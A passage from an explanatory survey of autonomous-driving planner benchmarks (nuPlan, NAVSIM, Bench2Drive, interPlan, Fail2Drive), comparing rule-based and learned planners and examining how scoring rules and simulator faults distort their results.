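The score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 89 without the sideways positions, to 88 without the choice of speeds, and to 86 without the forecasts. (NAVSIM, a later benchmark, takes its score from the scoring step.)

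For the open-loop part of the contest, Dauner and colleagues built a small network, PDM-Open. Its only inputs are the centre line and the car's own recent motion, so it has no information about other road users. A third planner, PDM-Hybrid, uses a similar network to adjust PDM-Closed's trajectory, but only beyond the first two seconds. nuPlan's controller uses only those first two seconds, so PDM-Hybrid makes the same manoeuvres as PDM-Closed.

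They compared the planners on 1,118 scenarios of the challenge's 14 types, a test set known as Val14:

| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
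| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and learning | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human recording | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The challenge ranked entries by the average of the three scores. On the figures above, PDM-Closed would average about 76 and PDM-Hybrid about 90, although the two drive identically. The runner-up in the challenge scored 87, so PDM-Closed would probably have lost without a network that never affected the driving. (The team's actual entry was an earlier version of the hybrid with a different network.)

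### Why the rankings reversed

The planner with the best open-loop score in the table has nearly the worst closed-loop score, because the two tests depend on different parts of the plan. To score well in open loop, a planner must predict the human's lane and speed over eight seconds, so PDM-Closed loses points when it picks another lane, even if that lane is free. Closed-loop driving depends on the first two seconds, where a small error can matter a great deal. Dauner and colleagues show a case in which PDM-Open plans along the human's lane, but once it is driving, it extrapolates its own small errors and leaves the road. ChauffeurNet's developers had encountered the same compounding error.

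In two of their experiments, a change to a planner raised its open-loop score but lowered its reactive score. Cutting the Intelligent Driver Model's maximum acceleration to a tenth raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 and lowered its reactive score from 77 to 54. Letting the hybrid's network correct the whole trajectory, including the first two seconds, raised the open-loop score from 84 to 87 and lowered the reactive score from 92 to 58.

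A related result came from nuScenes, an older dataset on which researchers commonly compared end-to-end systems in open-loop tests. Dauner and colleagues cite concurrent work by Zhai and colleagues, in which a small network was competitive on nuScenes using only the car's own current motion, such as its speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or anyone on it. A car mostly continues what it is already doing over a few seconds, so a low error on such a test is weak evidence that a system has understood the scene. nuPlan's eight-second horizon is more demanding. PDM-Open scored 69 in open loop with only the car's current state as input, and 85 with the centre line added. Even so, the best open-loop score in the table did not require information about other traffic.

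Some of PDM-Closed's advantage comes from the benchmark. The planner's scoring formula closely resembles the benchmark's own. The reactive traffic also follows the same car-following rule as the planner, which Karnchanachari and colleagues warn may favour rule-based planners like this one. The shared rule can't explain much of the advantage, since PDM-Closed scored just as well among replayed cars. The human recording's score of 80 in reactive traffic is also a misleading measure of human driving, because a recording cannot respond when the simulated cars around it behave differently from the real ones.

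### Better learned planners

The learned planners in the table were also weaker than they needed to be. Within months, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, trained versions of one network with different inputs. Versions that received the car's past motion scored about 90 in open loop but at most 61 in replayed traffic. A version that received only the car's current position and heading scored 81 in open loop and 86 in replayed traffic. Past motion raised the open-loop score but lowered the closed-loop score, which is the copycat problem again.

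The final planner, PlanTF, also uses speed, acceleration and steering, but training randomly hides these inputs so that the network cannot rely on them. PlanTF learns purely by imitation. On randomly chosen scenarios, it scored 86 in replayed traffic and 81 in reactive traffic, compared with 90 and 92 for PDM-Closed and 70 and 72 for the plain Intelligent Driver Model. PlanTF therefore beat the Intelligent Driver Model, a twenty-year-old rule that had earlier outscored every learned planner, but it still trailed PDM-Closed. Training in simulation also helped learned planners, as with DriveMLP.

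Rule-based planners do not outperform learned ones on every benchmark. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) compares planners in the CARLA simulator, including PDM-Lite, which is rule-based, and PlanT 2.0, which learns by imitation. Both receive exact object positions. On a set of long routes, PDM-Lite scored 98.8 and PlanT 2.0 scored 99.4. Both scored 100 on a test in which oncoming cars cut into the self-driving car's lane.

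### Waymo's scaling study

Waymo challenged the broader conclusion that open-loop results reveal little about driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 versions of a model that predicts the movements of several road users at once. They used roughly half a million hours of human driving, and varied both the model's size, from 0.9 to 118 million parameters, and the amount of training. As training compute increased, the loss and displacement error on unseen recordings both fell smoothly.

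To test driving, the researchers briefly trained the models further to plan for the ego vehicle along a given route. Each model then drove 30-second scenarios among replayed cars and simulated cars trained on human driving. At every step it sampled 128 trajectories, chose one close to the consensus, and followed it for a tenth of a second. The number of failed scenarios also fell smoothly as computing increased. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

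Waymo's explanation for the disagreement with Dauner and colleagues is persuasive. Earlier studies compared planners that differed in design, inputs and training objective, and any of these differences can raise one score while lowering the other. Waymo kept the design fixed and changed only the scale. A lower loss can therefore indicate a better driver within one family of models, but comparing PDM-Open with PDM-Closed on the same measure still doesn't show which drives better.

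The result is somewhat less surprising given how failure was defined. A scenario counted as failed if the car caused a collision, or if it got much further or much less far than the human driver. The last two conditions measure resemblance to the human, as does the training loss. The curve combines all three kinds of failure, so it does not show how quickly collisions alone fell.

### Rare scenarios and a planner that can change lanes

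PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and its score of 92 shows how seldom nuPlan requires lane changes. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced interPlan, a set of 80 scenarios made by adding objects, people or new destinations to nuPlan recordings. It has eight types of scenario, with ten of each: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, parked cars that need a small swerve, parked cars that block the lane, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero.

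PDM-Closed fell to 42. The five learned planners, none of which had trained on such scenes, scored between 4 and 25. Nearly every planner scored zero at accident sites. The scoring still had gaps. PDM-Closed got 62 in the lane-change scenarios without ever reaching the required lane, because driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane earned most of the points.

A larger model did not solve the problem. Hallgarten and colleagues had a language model choose the manoeuvre, such as merging left or waiting, and left the driving to PDM-Closed. The combination scored 53 with a 7-billion-parameter model, 48 with a 13-billion-parameter model, and 40 with GPT-3.5, which was below PDM-Closed alone. Language models that produced the trajectory themselves scored 16 to 22. A five-point difference can come from four of the 80 scenarios, so the ranking of the two smaller models is uncertain, but the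 scores show no gain from size. These were general language models, and those choosing manoeuvres had no extra training on driving, so the result doesn't contradict Waymo's finding about models that learn from more driving.

Two years later, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, made the rules more flexible. Their rule-based planner, RAD, differs from PDM-Closed in several ways:

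- It searches for a route again at every step instead of only at the start.
- It considers the centre lines of neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones.
- It adds a library of typical human trajectories to its proposals.
- It favours proposals that end closer to the destination.
- If the way is blocked, it reduces the penalties for leaving the normal driving area or direction.

They also built LAD, a learned planner based on a small language model. The table shows their results on interPlan and on Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios, in reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner is a learned planner that generates trajectories by gradually removing noise.

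| Planner | Type | Test14-hard | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.19 | 42 |
| RAD | Rules | 80.53 | 72 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 61.61 | 32 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 69.22 | 25 |
| LAD | Learned | 70.77 | 40 |

RAD scored 5.34 points higher than PDM-Closed on the hard set and 30 points higher on interPlan, but about the same on ordinary scenarios. Combining RAD with LAD raised the interPlan score only from 72 to 74. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty in these benchmarks is geometric, because the car needs to find a way around something and seldom has to interpret an ambiguous situation.

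They attribute the gain largely to lane changes and repeated route searches, but do not measure their effects separately on the hard set. On another group of nuPlan scenarios, searching again at every step added 1.17 points, the library of trajectories 0.48 and the neighbouring lanes 0.11. Those scenarios were easy enough for PDM-Closed to score almost 93, so lane changes may matter more on the hard set.

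### How a test set becomes "hard"

Cheng and colleagues created Test14-hard by running PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each of the 14 types and keeping the 20 of each type on which it did worst. The set is therefore especially hard for PDM-Closed. If the planner used for selection fails whenever its lane is blocked, many of the selected scenarios will have blocked lanes, and another planner can gain many points just by handling them.

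In replayed traffic, PDM-Closed scored 25 points lower on the hard scenarios than on the random ones, PlanTF 14 points lower and the human recording 8 points lower. Cheng and colleagues took PlanTF's lead on the hard set as a sign that it generalises better to rare situations, but some of that lead must come from choosing scenarios where PDM-Closed fails. In reactive traffic, PlanTF dropped slightly more than PDM-Closed, by 19 points against 16, so the choice of scenarios does not fully explain the results.

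Choosing scenarios by failure also collects faults in the simulator. Before building interPlan, Hallgarten and colleagues looked at the 51 scenarios in Val14 on which PDM-Closed scored below 60:

| What went wrong | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| The car started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
| An object suddenly appeared in front of the car | 7 |
| Simulated cars drove dangerously, for example through a red light | 8 |
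| A replayed pedestrian did not react to the car | 6 |
| Simulated cars ignored the car at a merge | 4 |
| PDM-Closed made a basic error, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |

The simulator caused or contributed to 38 of the 51. None of the scenarios required an interactive lane change. Test14-hard comes from the same simulator and a similar selection, so it probably contains some of the same faults, which a planner cannot overcome by driving better.

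The human score on the hard set is easy to misread because it depends on how the other traffic is simulated. In Cheng and colleagues' results, the recorded human drive scores 85.96 in replayed traffic and 68.80 in reactive traffic. Ghosh and colleagues compare RAD's 80.53 in reactive traffic with the 85.96, and calculate that RAD comes within 5.43 points of the human expert. PDM-Closed had already scored above 68.80 in reactive traffic, so RAD's score does not show that it drives nearly as well as a person.

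Another approach is to specify a danger first and then look for recordings where it could occur. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) edits ordinary scenes to match a formal description of the danger, such as a car ahead braking sharply, while keeping it avoidable. In 82 such braking cases, Diffusion Planner failed in 28 per cent, compared with 9 per cent of the unedited scenes. Flow Planner, another learned planner, failed in 57 per cent, compared with 14 per cent. In almost all the failures, the planner was at fault for hitting the braking car.

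## NAVSIM and Bench2Drive: what benchmark scores measure

nuPlan gives planners the exact positions of other road users, so it can't test an end-to-end system, which works from camera images. Two benchmarks from 2024 do. NAVSIM uses real camera images but lets the system plan only once per scene. Bench2Drive lets the system drive, but in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated images. Research papers now routinely quote both scores, and both can mislead.

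### NAVSIM's score, term by term

*NAVSIM* (2024) builds its test from 120 hours of the nuPlan recordings. The planner can use images from eight cameras, lidar data, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, straight on or right. It outputs a single trajectory for the next four seconds. Software then drives a simulated car along this trajectory while all other road users replay their recorded movements. The test is still open-loop, because the planner never has to deal with the results. Unlike displacement error, however, the score depends on what would have happened to the car:

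$$\text{score}=NC\cdot DAC\cdot\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}$$

- $NC$ (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist and is at fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Being hit while stationary doesn't count, and neither do certain collisions from behind.
- $DAC$ (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 if it stays on it.
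- $TTC$ (time to collision) is 0 if, at any moment, the car is only a short time away from hitting another vehicle at its current speed and heading. Otherwise it is 1.
- $C$ (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within fixed limits.
- $EP$ (ego progress) is the distance the car covers along the route, as a share of what PDM-Closed could cover safely. It cannot exceed 1.

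Suppose PDM-Closed could cover 40 metres in the four seconds. Four plans would then score as follows, out of 100:

| Plan | NC | DAC | TTC | C | EP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, 24 metres | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 83.3 |
| Brisk, 38 metres | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 97.9 |
| Brisk, but too close to the car ahead | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 56.3 |
| Brisk, and hits the car ahead | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

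A car that starts at rest and never moves can score 7/12, or 58.3 out of 100, which is higher than the score of the fast car that follows too closely.

Most recorded driving is too easy to be a useful test. On the unfiltered recordings, a car that keeps its speed and heading scores 79. NAVSIM's developers therefore removed every scene in which such a car scored above 80, and its score on the remaining 12,000 test scenes is 20.6. They also removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 80, mainly to get rid of faulty labels, so the human score of 94.8 is partly a result of the filtering. The human driver loses most of the other 5.2 points on progress, because PDM-Closed would have gone further.

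The filtering made it harder to score well without information about the car's surroundings. A small network that received only the car's speed, acceleration and instruction scored 65.6, while the camera-based systems scored between 83 and 84. Size and training compute made little difference among the camera-based systems. TransFuser, which trained on one graphics processor for a day, scored 84.0, the same as a system that trained on 80 for three days.

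The NAVSIM score leaves out traffic lights and stop signs. Every scene also starts from a position a human driver had reached, so the score doesn't penalise a planner that can't recover from its own errors. *NAVSIM* acknowledges this and recommends testing in CARLA as well.

### Follow-up views in the second version

To test recovery, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage. They used 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that rebuilds a recorded scene from many small, soft-edged blobs of colour, so that software can render it from positions where no camera ever was. The test works like this:

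1. The planner receives the real images and plans four seconds ahead. A simulated car follows the plan among vehicles that react to it, and this stage gets a score $s_1$.
2. The planner then receives several synthetic views, about twelve on average in the researchers' experiments. Each shows the scene four seconds later from a different position near the one the human driver had reached, up to two metres to the side and at five-metre intervals along the road.
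3. It makes a new plan for each view, and each plan gets its own score $s_2^i$.
4. The final score is $s_1$ multiplied by a weighted average of these scores.

The weights depend on where the first plan left the car:

$$\text{score}=s_1\sum_i \hat{w}_i\,s_2^i,\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the point where the first plan ended, $x_i$ is the point from which view $i$ starts, and $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The researchers set $\sigma^2$ to 0.1. With distances in metres, a view half a metre from the end of the first plan gets a weight of 0.29 before scaling, and a view a metre away gets 0.007. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the views closest to the end of the first plan. Every view exists before the test begins, so the simulator does not have to render anything while the planner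 runs.

The new version also penalises driving against traffic or through a red light, and adds terms for lane keeping and smoothness from one plan to the next. It does not count any violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene. This prevents unfair penalties for swerving around an obstacle, but Cao and colleagues concede that it may also hide real faults.

Scores are much lower than in the first version, partly because the two stage scores are multiplied, so 80 in both gives 64 overall. Starting out of position also lowers scores. In the first stage, a camera-only planner trained on real images scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered copies of them. On the shifted follow-up views it scored 44.2, although its perception was barely worse there than on the rendered copies. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the planner's difficulty with unfamiliar positions,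 the weakness that ChauffeurNet's perturbed paths were meant to fix.

Across 83 planners, the two-stage score correlated at 0.89 with closed-loop scores in nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage score. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the two-stage score predicts performance on real roads.

Papers often apply the new formula to the old test scenes and skip the follow-up views, although Cao and colleagues discourage this. DrivoR, a planner that scores candidate trajectories, gets 90.1 this way but 54.5 on the full two-stage test.

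### Bench2Drive's driving score

*Bench2Drive* consists of 220 short routes in CARLA. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) puts their length at about 150 metres and notes that each contains exactly one dangerous situation, so they reveal little about planning over a long drive. The planner drives the whole route, and the other traffic reacts to it. *SafeDrive* (2026), which describes a planner of that name, gives the formula for the driving score:

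$$DS=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i\prod_j p_{ij}$$

$RC_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, and each infraction $j$ multiplies it by a factor $p_{ij}$. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.65 for hitting anything else. It is 0.70 for running a red light, failing to give way or taking more than four minutes to complete the scenario. Distance driven off the road doesn't count towards completion.

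Suppose a van blocks the lane just before a traffic light. One car overtakes the van, scrapes it, runs the red light and reaches the end of the route. It scores $100\times0.60\times0.70=42$. A second car stops behind the van after 60 per cent of the route and stays there. If it incurs no penalty, it scores 60. Both runs count as failures in the success rate, the share of routes that a car completes without an infraction.

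CARLA's usual rules also multiply the score by 0.70 for driving too slowly. *SimLingo* (2025) explains that Bench2Drive ignores this penalty and reports speed separately, as "efficiency". The planner Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 with the penalty and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's rules, which also allow more time.

Without the penalty, a planner can gain points by slowing down. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested one trained model with different rules for choosing among the speeds it rated as safe. When the model took the middle speed, its driving score was 74.29 and it succeeded on 49 per cent of the routes, compared with 69.53 and 40 per cent when it took the fastest. A gap of five points between two published planners may therefore reflect only how fast they drive.

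### Eight planners on both benchmarks

NAVSIM is far cheaper to run than Bench2Drive, so it would be useful if one predicted the other. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, searched published papers for planners with scores on both. They found eight with complete figures, using the first version of NAVSIM:

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Collision term | Progress term | Bench2Drive driving score |
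|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

Rank correlation measures how closely the two benchmarks agree on the order of the planners. It is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.90 for NAVSIM's full score. Among the score's parts, it was 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for drivable-area compliance, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for the collision term. Distance from the human path showed no significant relation to the driving score, but that was tested on a different set of seven planners, only three of which are among these eight.

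Hitting another vehicle cuts a route's Bench2Drive score by 40 per cent, so avoiding collisions matters there despite the correlation of 0.45. All eight planners have collision terms between 97.8 and 99.5, so differences of a few tenths of a point decide the ranking. Leaving out SafeDrive alone raises the correlation for the collision term from 0.45 to about 0.67, and the one for progress from 0.83 to 0.89.

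SafeDrive scores best of all eight planners on collisions, drivable area and time to collision. It ranks third in NAVSIM but fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to excessive caution. They say that SafeDrive avoids trouble in a four-second scene by holding back, but is penalised for slowness and timeouts when it has to complete a route.

This explanation is plausible, but the figures give it little support. Wang and colleagues say the rules for these driving scores don't penalise slowness. SafeDrive also makes more progress in NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, both of which beat it in Bench2Drive. SafeDrive's score may include the penalty, since its paper lists a factor of 0.70 for driving too slowly. If so, part of the drop would come from comparing scores calculated under different rules. Nobody has published the infraction records needed to settle this.

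There are also only eight planners, and they differ in cameras, network size and training data as well as in how they plan. Most of the driving scores come from a single run, although the same model's score can vary by about five points between runs. Wang and colleagues add that making a planner bolder would not necessarily raise its driving score, because progress and driving score may both depend on some other skill, such as judging speed well.

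They also suggest why progress might matter more over a whole route. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses very little of its NAVSIM score. On a longer drive, the same car may miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time.

### What an audit found in Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive's figures are less reliable than its status as the standard closed-loop benchmark suggests. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, October 2026) reran eight planners on all 220 routes and found one fault in the comfort score and two in how the benchmark guides the car.

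The comfort score was meant to measure how smoothly a car drives. Bench2Drive took the limits from nuPlan, which had calibrated them on human driving, but made several mistakes in adapting them:

- The code assumed ten measurements per second, while CARLA records twenty, so jerk came out twice as high as it was.
- It smoothed the measurements over too short a period, which left in noise that a passenger would never feel.
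- It compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made them look about 57 times too large.
- It used the turning rate itself where it should have used the change in that rate.

As a result, almost any second in which the car moved counted as uncomfortable. The benchmark scored each second separately, so every second a car spent stuck counted as comfortable. Across the eight planners, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary. UniAD and VAD, another end-to-end research model from 2023, had the two highest comfort scores and the two lowest driving scores. Each was stationary over 45 per cent of the time.

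Correcting the code reduced the correlation to 0.66. To remove the remaining correlation, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues divided each route into 100 equal stretches and scored comfort by distance, so that a stationary car gets no points. The correlation then fell to 0.06.

With the corrected score, and after allowing for speed, the researchers found no trade-off between driving well and comfort, although eight planners are too few to rule out a weak one. The old score had made better planners appear to give less comfortable rides, as if handling emergencies well required harsh manoeuvres. Faster planners tended to be less comfortable. Jaeger and colleagues' CaRL planner was the smoothest for its speed, although its reward contains no term for comfort.

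The second fault is that Bench2Drive's default controller, which turns the planner's trajectory into steering and braking, can override the planner's steering. It calculates two steering angles, one towards a point about four metres along the trajectory and one towards a navigation point on the route. It uses the navigation angle whenever that angle is smaller, or when the car is following its trajectory badly. The designers wanted to steady the car on straight roads and help it with sudden turns, but in some scenarios the controller overrode the planner in more than half of all frames.

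Suppose a broken-down car blocks the lane and the planner plans a sharp turn around it. The navigation point lies almost straight ahead, beyond the obstacle, so the controller follows its smaller angle and steers towards the broken-down car. The override can also help a bad planner. If the planner drifts towards the kerb, the controller may bring the car back to the route, which prevents the errors that a closed-loop test is supposed to expose.

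Of the eight planners, only UniAD and VAD use this controller. The researchers tested both with and without the override, and added a blind car that always drives at 5 metres per second and steers towards the navigation point:

| Planner | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blind car at constant speed | 48.57 | 20% |
| UniAD, default controller | 53.42 | 30% |
| UniAD, no override | 19.76 | 0% |
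| VAD, default controller | 52.37 | 30% |
| VAD, no override | 52.49 | 30% |

Two of the field's best-known systems scored less than five points above a car that does not perceive its surroundings. Without the override, UniAD's score fell sharply while VAD's hardly changed, so their default scores are not comparable.

These tests used a ten-route subset meant for development, so a success rate of 30 per cent means three completed routes. The blind car completed two. UniAD's fall of almost 34 points is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation, but it probably overstates the effect on the full benchmark. On all 220 routes, with the override removed and the navigation points corrected, UniAD scored 37.58, about eight points below the 45.81 published in Wang and colleagues' comparison. VAD scored 46.18, about four points above its published figure. UniAD already ranked last among the eight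 planners in that comparison, so the correction doesn't change the rank correlations.

In the audit, the researchers also observed that UniAD's perception and prediction worked well, but that its planning module made little use of their output. This suggests that the planning module is the weak part, which fits Look's experiment, in which UniAD drove better after hand-written planners replaced its own.

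### Steering towards the navigation point

A planner can learn the same habit that the controller imposes. Benchmarks give a planner its route either as a command such as "turn left" or as a navigation point some distance ahead. Jaeger and others, cited by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, found that planners given such a point learn to steer towards it as a shortcut.

The shortcut is easy to learn by imitation because the expert in the training data follows the route, so its path nearly always passes close to the point. A network can therefore predict the expert's steering quite well by aiming at the point, without working out where the lane goes. This even looks like an ability to recover, because when the car drifts left, the point is to its right and the car steers back. But the point contains no information about obstacles, and a car that aims straight at a point around a bend will cut the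 corner. The blind car in the audit scored 48.57 on those ten routes by following the point alone.

The third fault the audit found was in how the benchmark places the point, which affects any planner that depends on it. In the training data, the point was usually about five metres ahead and moved smoothly. In the test, UniAD's was typically 65 metres ahead, jumped forward by tens of metres at a time, and was behind the car in 14 per cent of frames. Commands such as "turn right" came from the same point, so they also changed at the wrong moment. When the researchers placed the points as in training, with the override still off, UniAD's score rose from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32. Some of what the benchmark had counted as bad driving therefore came from the mismatch between training and test. The researchers did not check whether the other six planners have the same problem.

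### Simulators built from real drives

CARLA's computer-generated streets look different from real ones, and NAVSIM uses real images but doesn't let the planner drive. Neural-reconstruction simulators try to offer both realistic images and driving. They rebuild a recorded drive as a 3D scene, usually by Gaussian splatting, and render new camera images as the car moves. The planner can then leave the recorded path and must handle the situations that result. *HUGSIM* (2024) introduced the simulator that Look used, and Gao and colleagues trained openpilot in AlpaSim, a simulator from the chip company NVIDIA.

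Gao and colleagues compared several planners on NAVSIM and in both simulators. In AlpaSim, a collision or a departure from the road or route sets the score to zero. Otherwise, the score depends on progress, and a planner gets full marks for covering 80 per cent of the distance the human drove.

| Planner | NAVSIM (first version) | AlpaSim score | AlpaSim scenes with zero, of 433 | HUGSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
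| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 217 | 0.322 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 245 | 0.461 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 299 | 0.280 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 63 | 0.457 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 35 | 0.460 |
| openpilot, unmodified | 82.0 | 0.377 | 247 | 0.182 |

The planner with the highest NAVSIM score failed in half of the AlpaSim scenes, while py123d_garage and Lao Siji, which had lower scores, did far better. These two had trained in AlpaSim, whereas the others had never been trained on its rendered images, so the gap reflects training in the simulator as well as driving skill. Still, the strong correlation that Wang and colleagues found between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive doesn't extend to every closed-loop test.

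Standing still also distorts results in HUGSIM. The unmodified openpilot had the best collision and time-to-collision figures of all the planners, but completed only 22 per cent of each route on average because it often stalled.

Much of what happens in these simulators still comes from the recording. In the AlpaSim challenge, the other road users replay their movements and don't react, and traffic lights don't affect the score. Gao and colleagues describe how a car that stops correctly but sets off a little late can be hit by the replayed car behind it. Setting off early is also risky, because the other cars' recorded movements fit the human driver's timing. In 31 of 35 front collisions for which Gao and colleagues knew the human's timing, Lao Siji was ahead of the human's recorded position, typically by two seconds. HUGSIM does include cars that steer towards the planner's car, as in Look's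 study. However, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues point out that its score, derived from NAVSIM's, still evaluates the planned trajectory instead of the path the car drove.

*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) also describes a limit of the rendered images. Developers fit each reconstruction to one recorded drive, so the simulator has to estimate views that no camera captured. It has to estimate more as the car strays further from that drive, which is when a test of recovery matters most. The paper also found that rendering changed UniAD's plans even when the car stayed on its recorded path. When both the current and recent images were rendered, UniAD's planned positions differed by 0.61 metres on average from those it planned with real images. Half a metre can decide whether a car clears a parked van, so some failures in these simulators may be due to the rendering.

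### Leading scores in late 2026

These are among the highest recent scores for learned planners that work from sensor data. The scores for NAVSIM's second version date from March 2026, and the others from October and November.

| Benchmark | Planner | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | DrivoR | 93.7 | Human recording: 94.8 |
| NAVSIM, second version | DrivoR | 54.5 | PDM-Closed: 56.6 |
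| Bench2Drive | TFv6 | 94.47 | PDM-Lite: 96.59 |

PDM-Closed and PDM-Lite are both privileged, meaning that they plan from ground-truth information about the scene. TFv6, the latest version of TransFuser, uses only sensor data but scores within about two points of PDM-Lite and far above UniAD and VAD.

None of these numbers is a crash rate. DrivoR's 93.7 does not mean that it drives almost as safely as a person, because most of the human's missing points are for making less progress than PDM-Closed. The collision term is more informative. DriveSuprim's 98.6 looks nearly perfect, but it means that the planner caused a collision in at least 1.4 per cent of the test scenes, or about 170 of 12,000. Each scene lasts four seconds, and the human drivers caused no collisions in any of them. (The planner could not revise its plan during those seconds, as it would on the road.)

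TFv6 succeeded on 86 per cent of Bench2Drive's 220 routes and failed on about 31. Every route contains a staged hazard, and nobody knows how often a real car would encounter each one, so the failures can't be converted into crashes per mile. The routes total only about 20 miles, so even a perfect score would be almost no evidence of how often a planner crashes in ordinary traffic. The benchmark's official training data also covers the same 44 kinds of scenario as its test routes, so a planner can do well without handling an unfamiliar kind.

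## Fail2Drive: the same road with one unfamiliar thing added

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well planners trained in CARLA cope with unfamiliar situations. It compares how each planner drives in an ordinary CARLA scene and in a copy of that scene with one unfamiliar thing added. The success rate of seven learned planners was on average 22.8 per cent lower in the altered scenes.

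### One hundred pairs of routes

Fail2Drive has 200 routes, arranged in 100 pairs, on one large CARLA map. The routes average 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting point and traffic. The first is a standard CARLA scene, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. The second is the same scene with one thing changed, such as a zebra in place of the pedestrian.

When a planner fails in an unusual scene, the cause could be a tight bend or heavy traffic rather than the unfamiliar element. Fail2Drive keeps the bend and the traffic the same on both routes, so the unfamiliar element must account for the difference in score. Earlier CARLA benchmarks could not isolate the effect of such elements because they used the same objects and scenarios for training and testing. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its routes, scenarios or new objects, but allow pretraining on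 other data, including images and text from the internet.

The changes fall into 17 classes, which the researchers group into four categories:

- **Ignoring:** the car should drive on as normal, for example past a construction site in the opposite lane or a picture of a child on an advertisement.
- **Steering around:** an unfamiliar obstacle, or a familiar one in an odd position, blocks part of the lane.
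- **Slowing or stopping:** the reason to slow down looks unfamiliar, such as an animal, a partly covered stop sign or a braking car whose brake lights don't work.
- **New behaviour:** the car must do something that planners rarely or never saw in training, such as waiting at a road with no way through.

### How far the planners fell

The table shows each planner's success rate, averaged over three runs. TransFuser++ is an earlier version of TFv6.

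| Planner | Input | Ordinary routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
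| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | Exact object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

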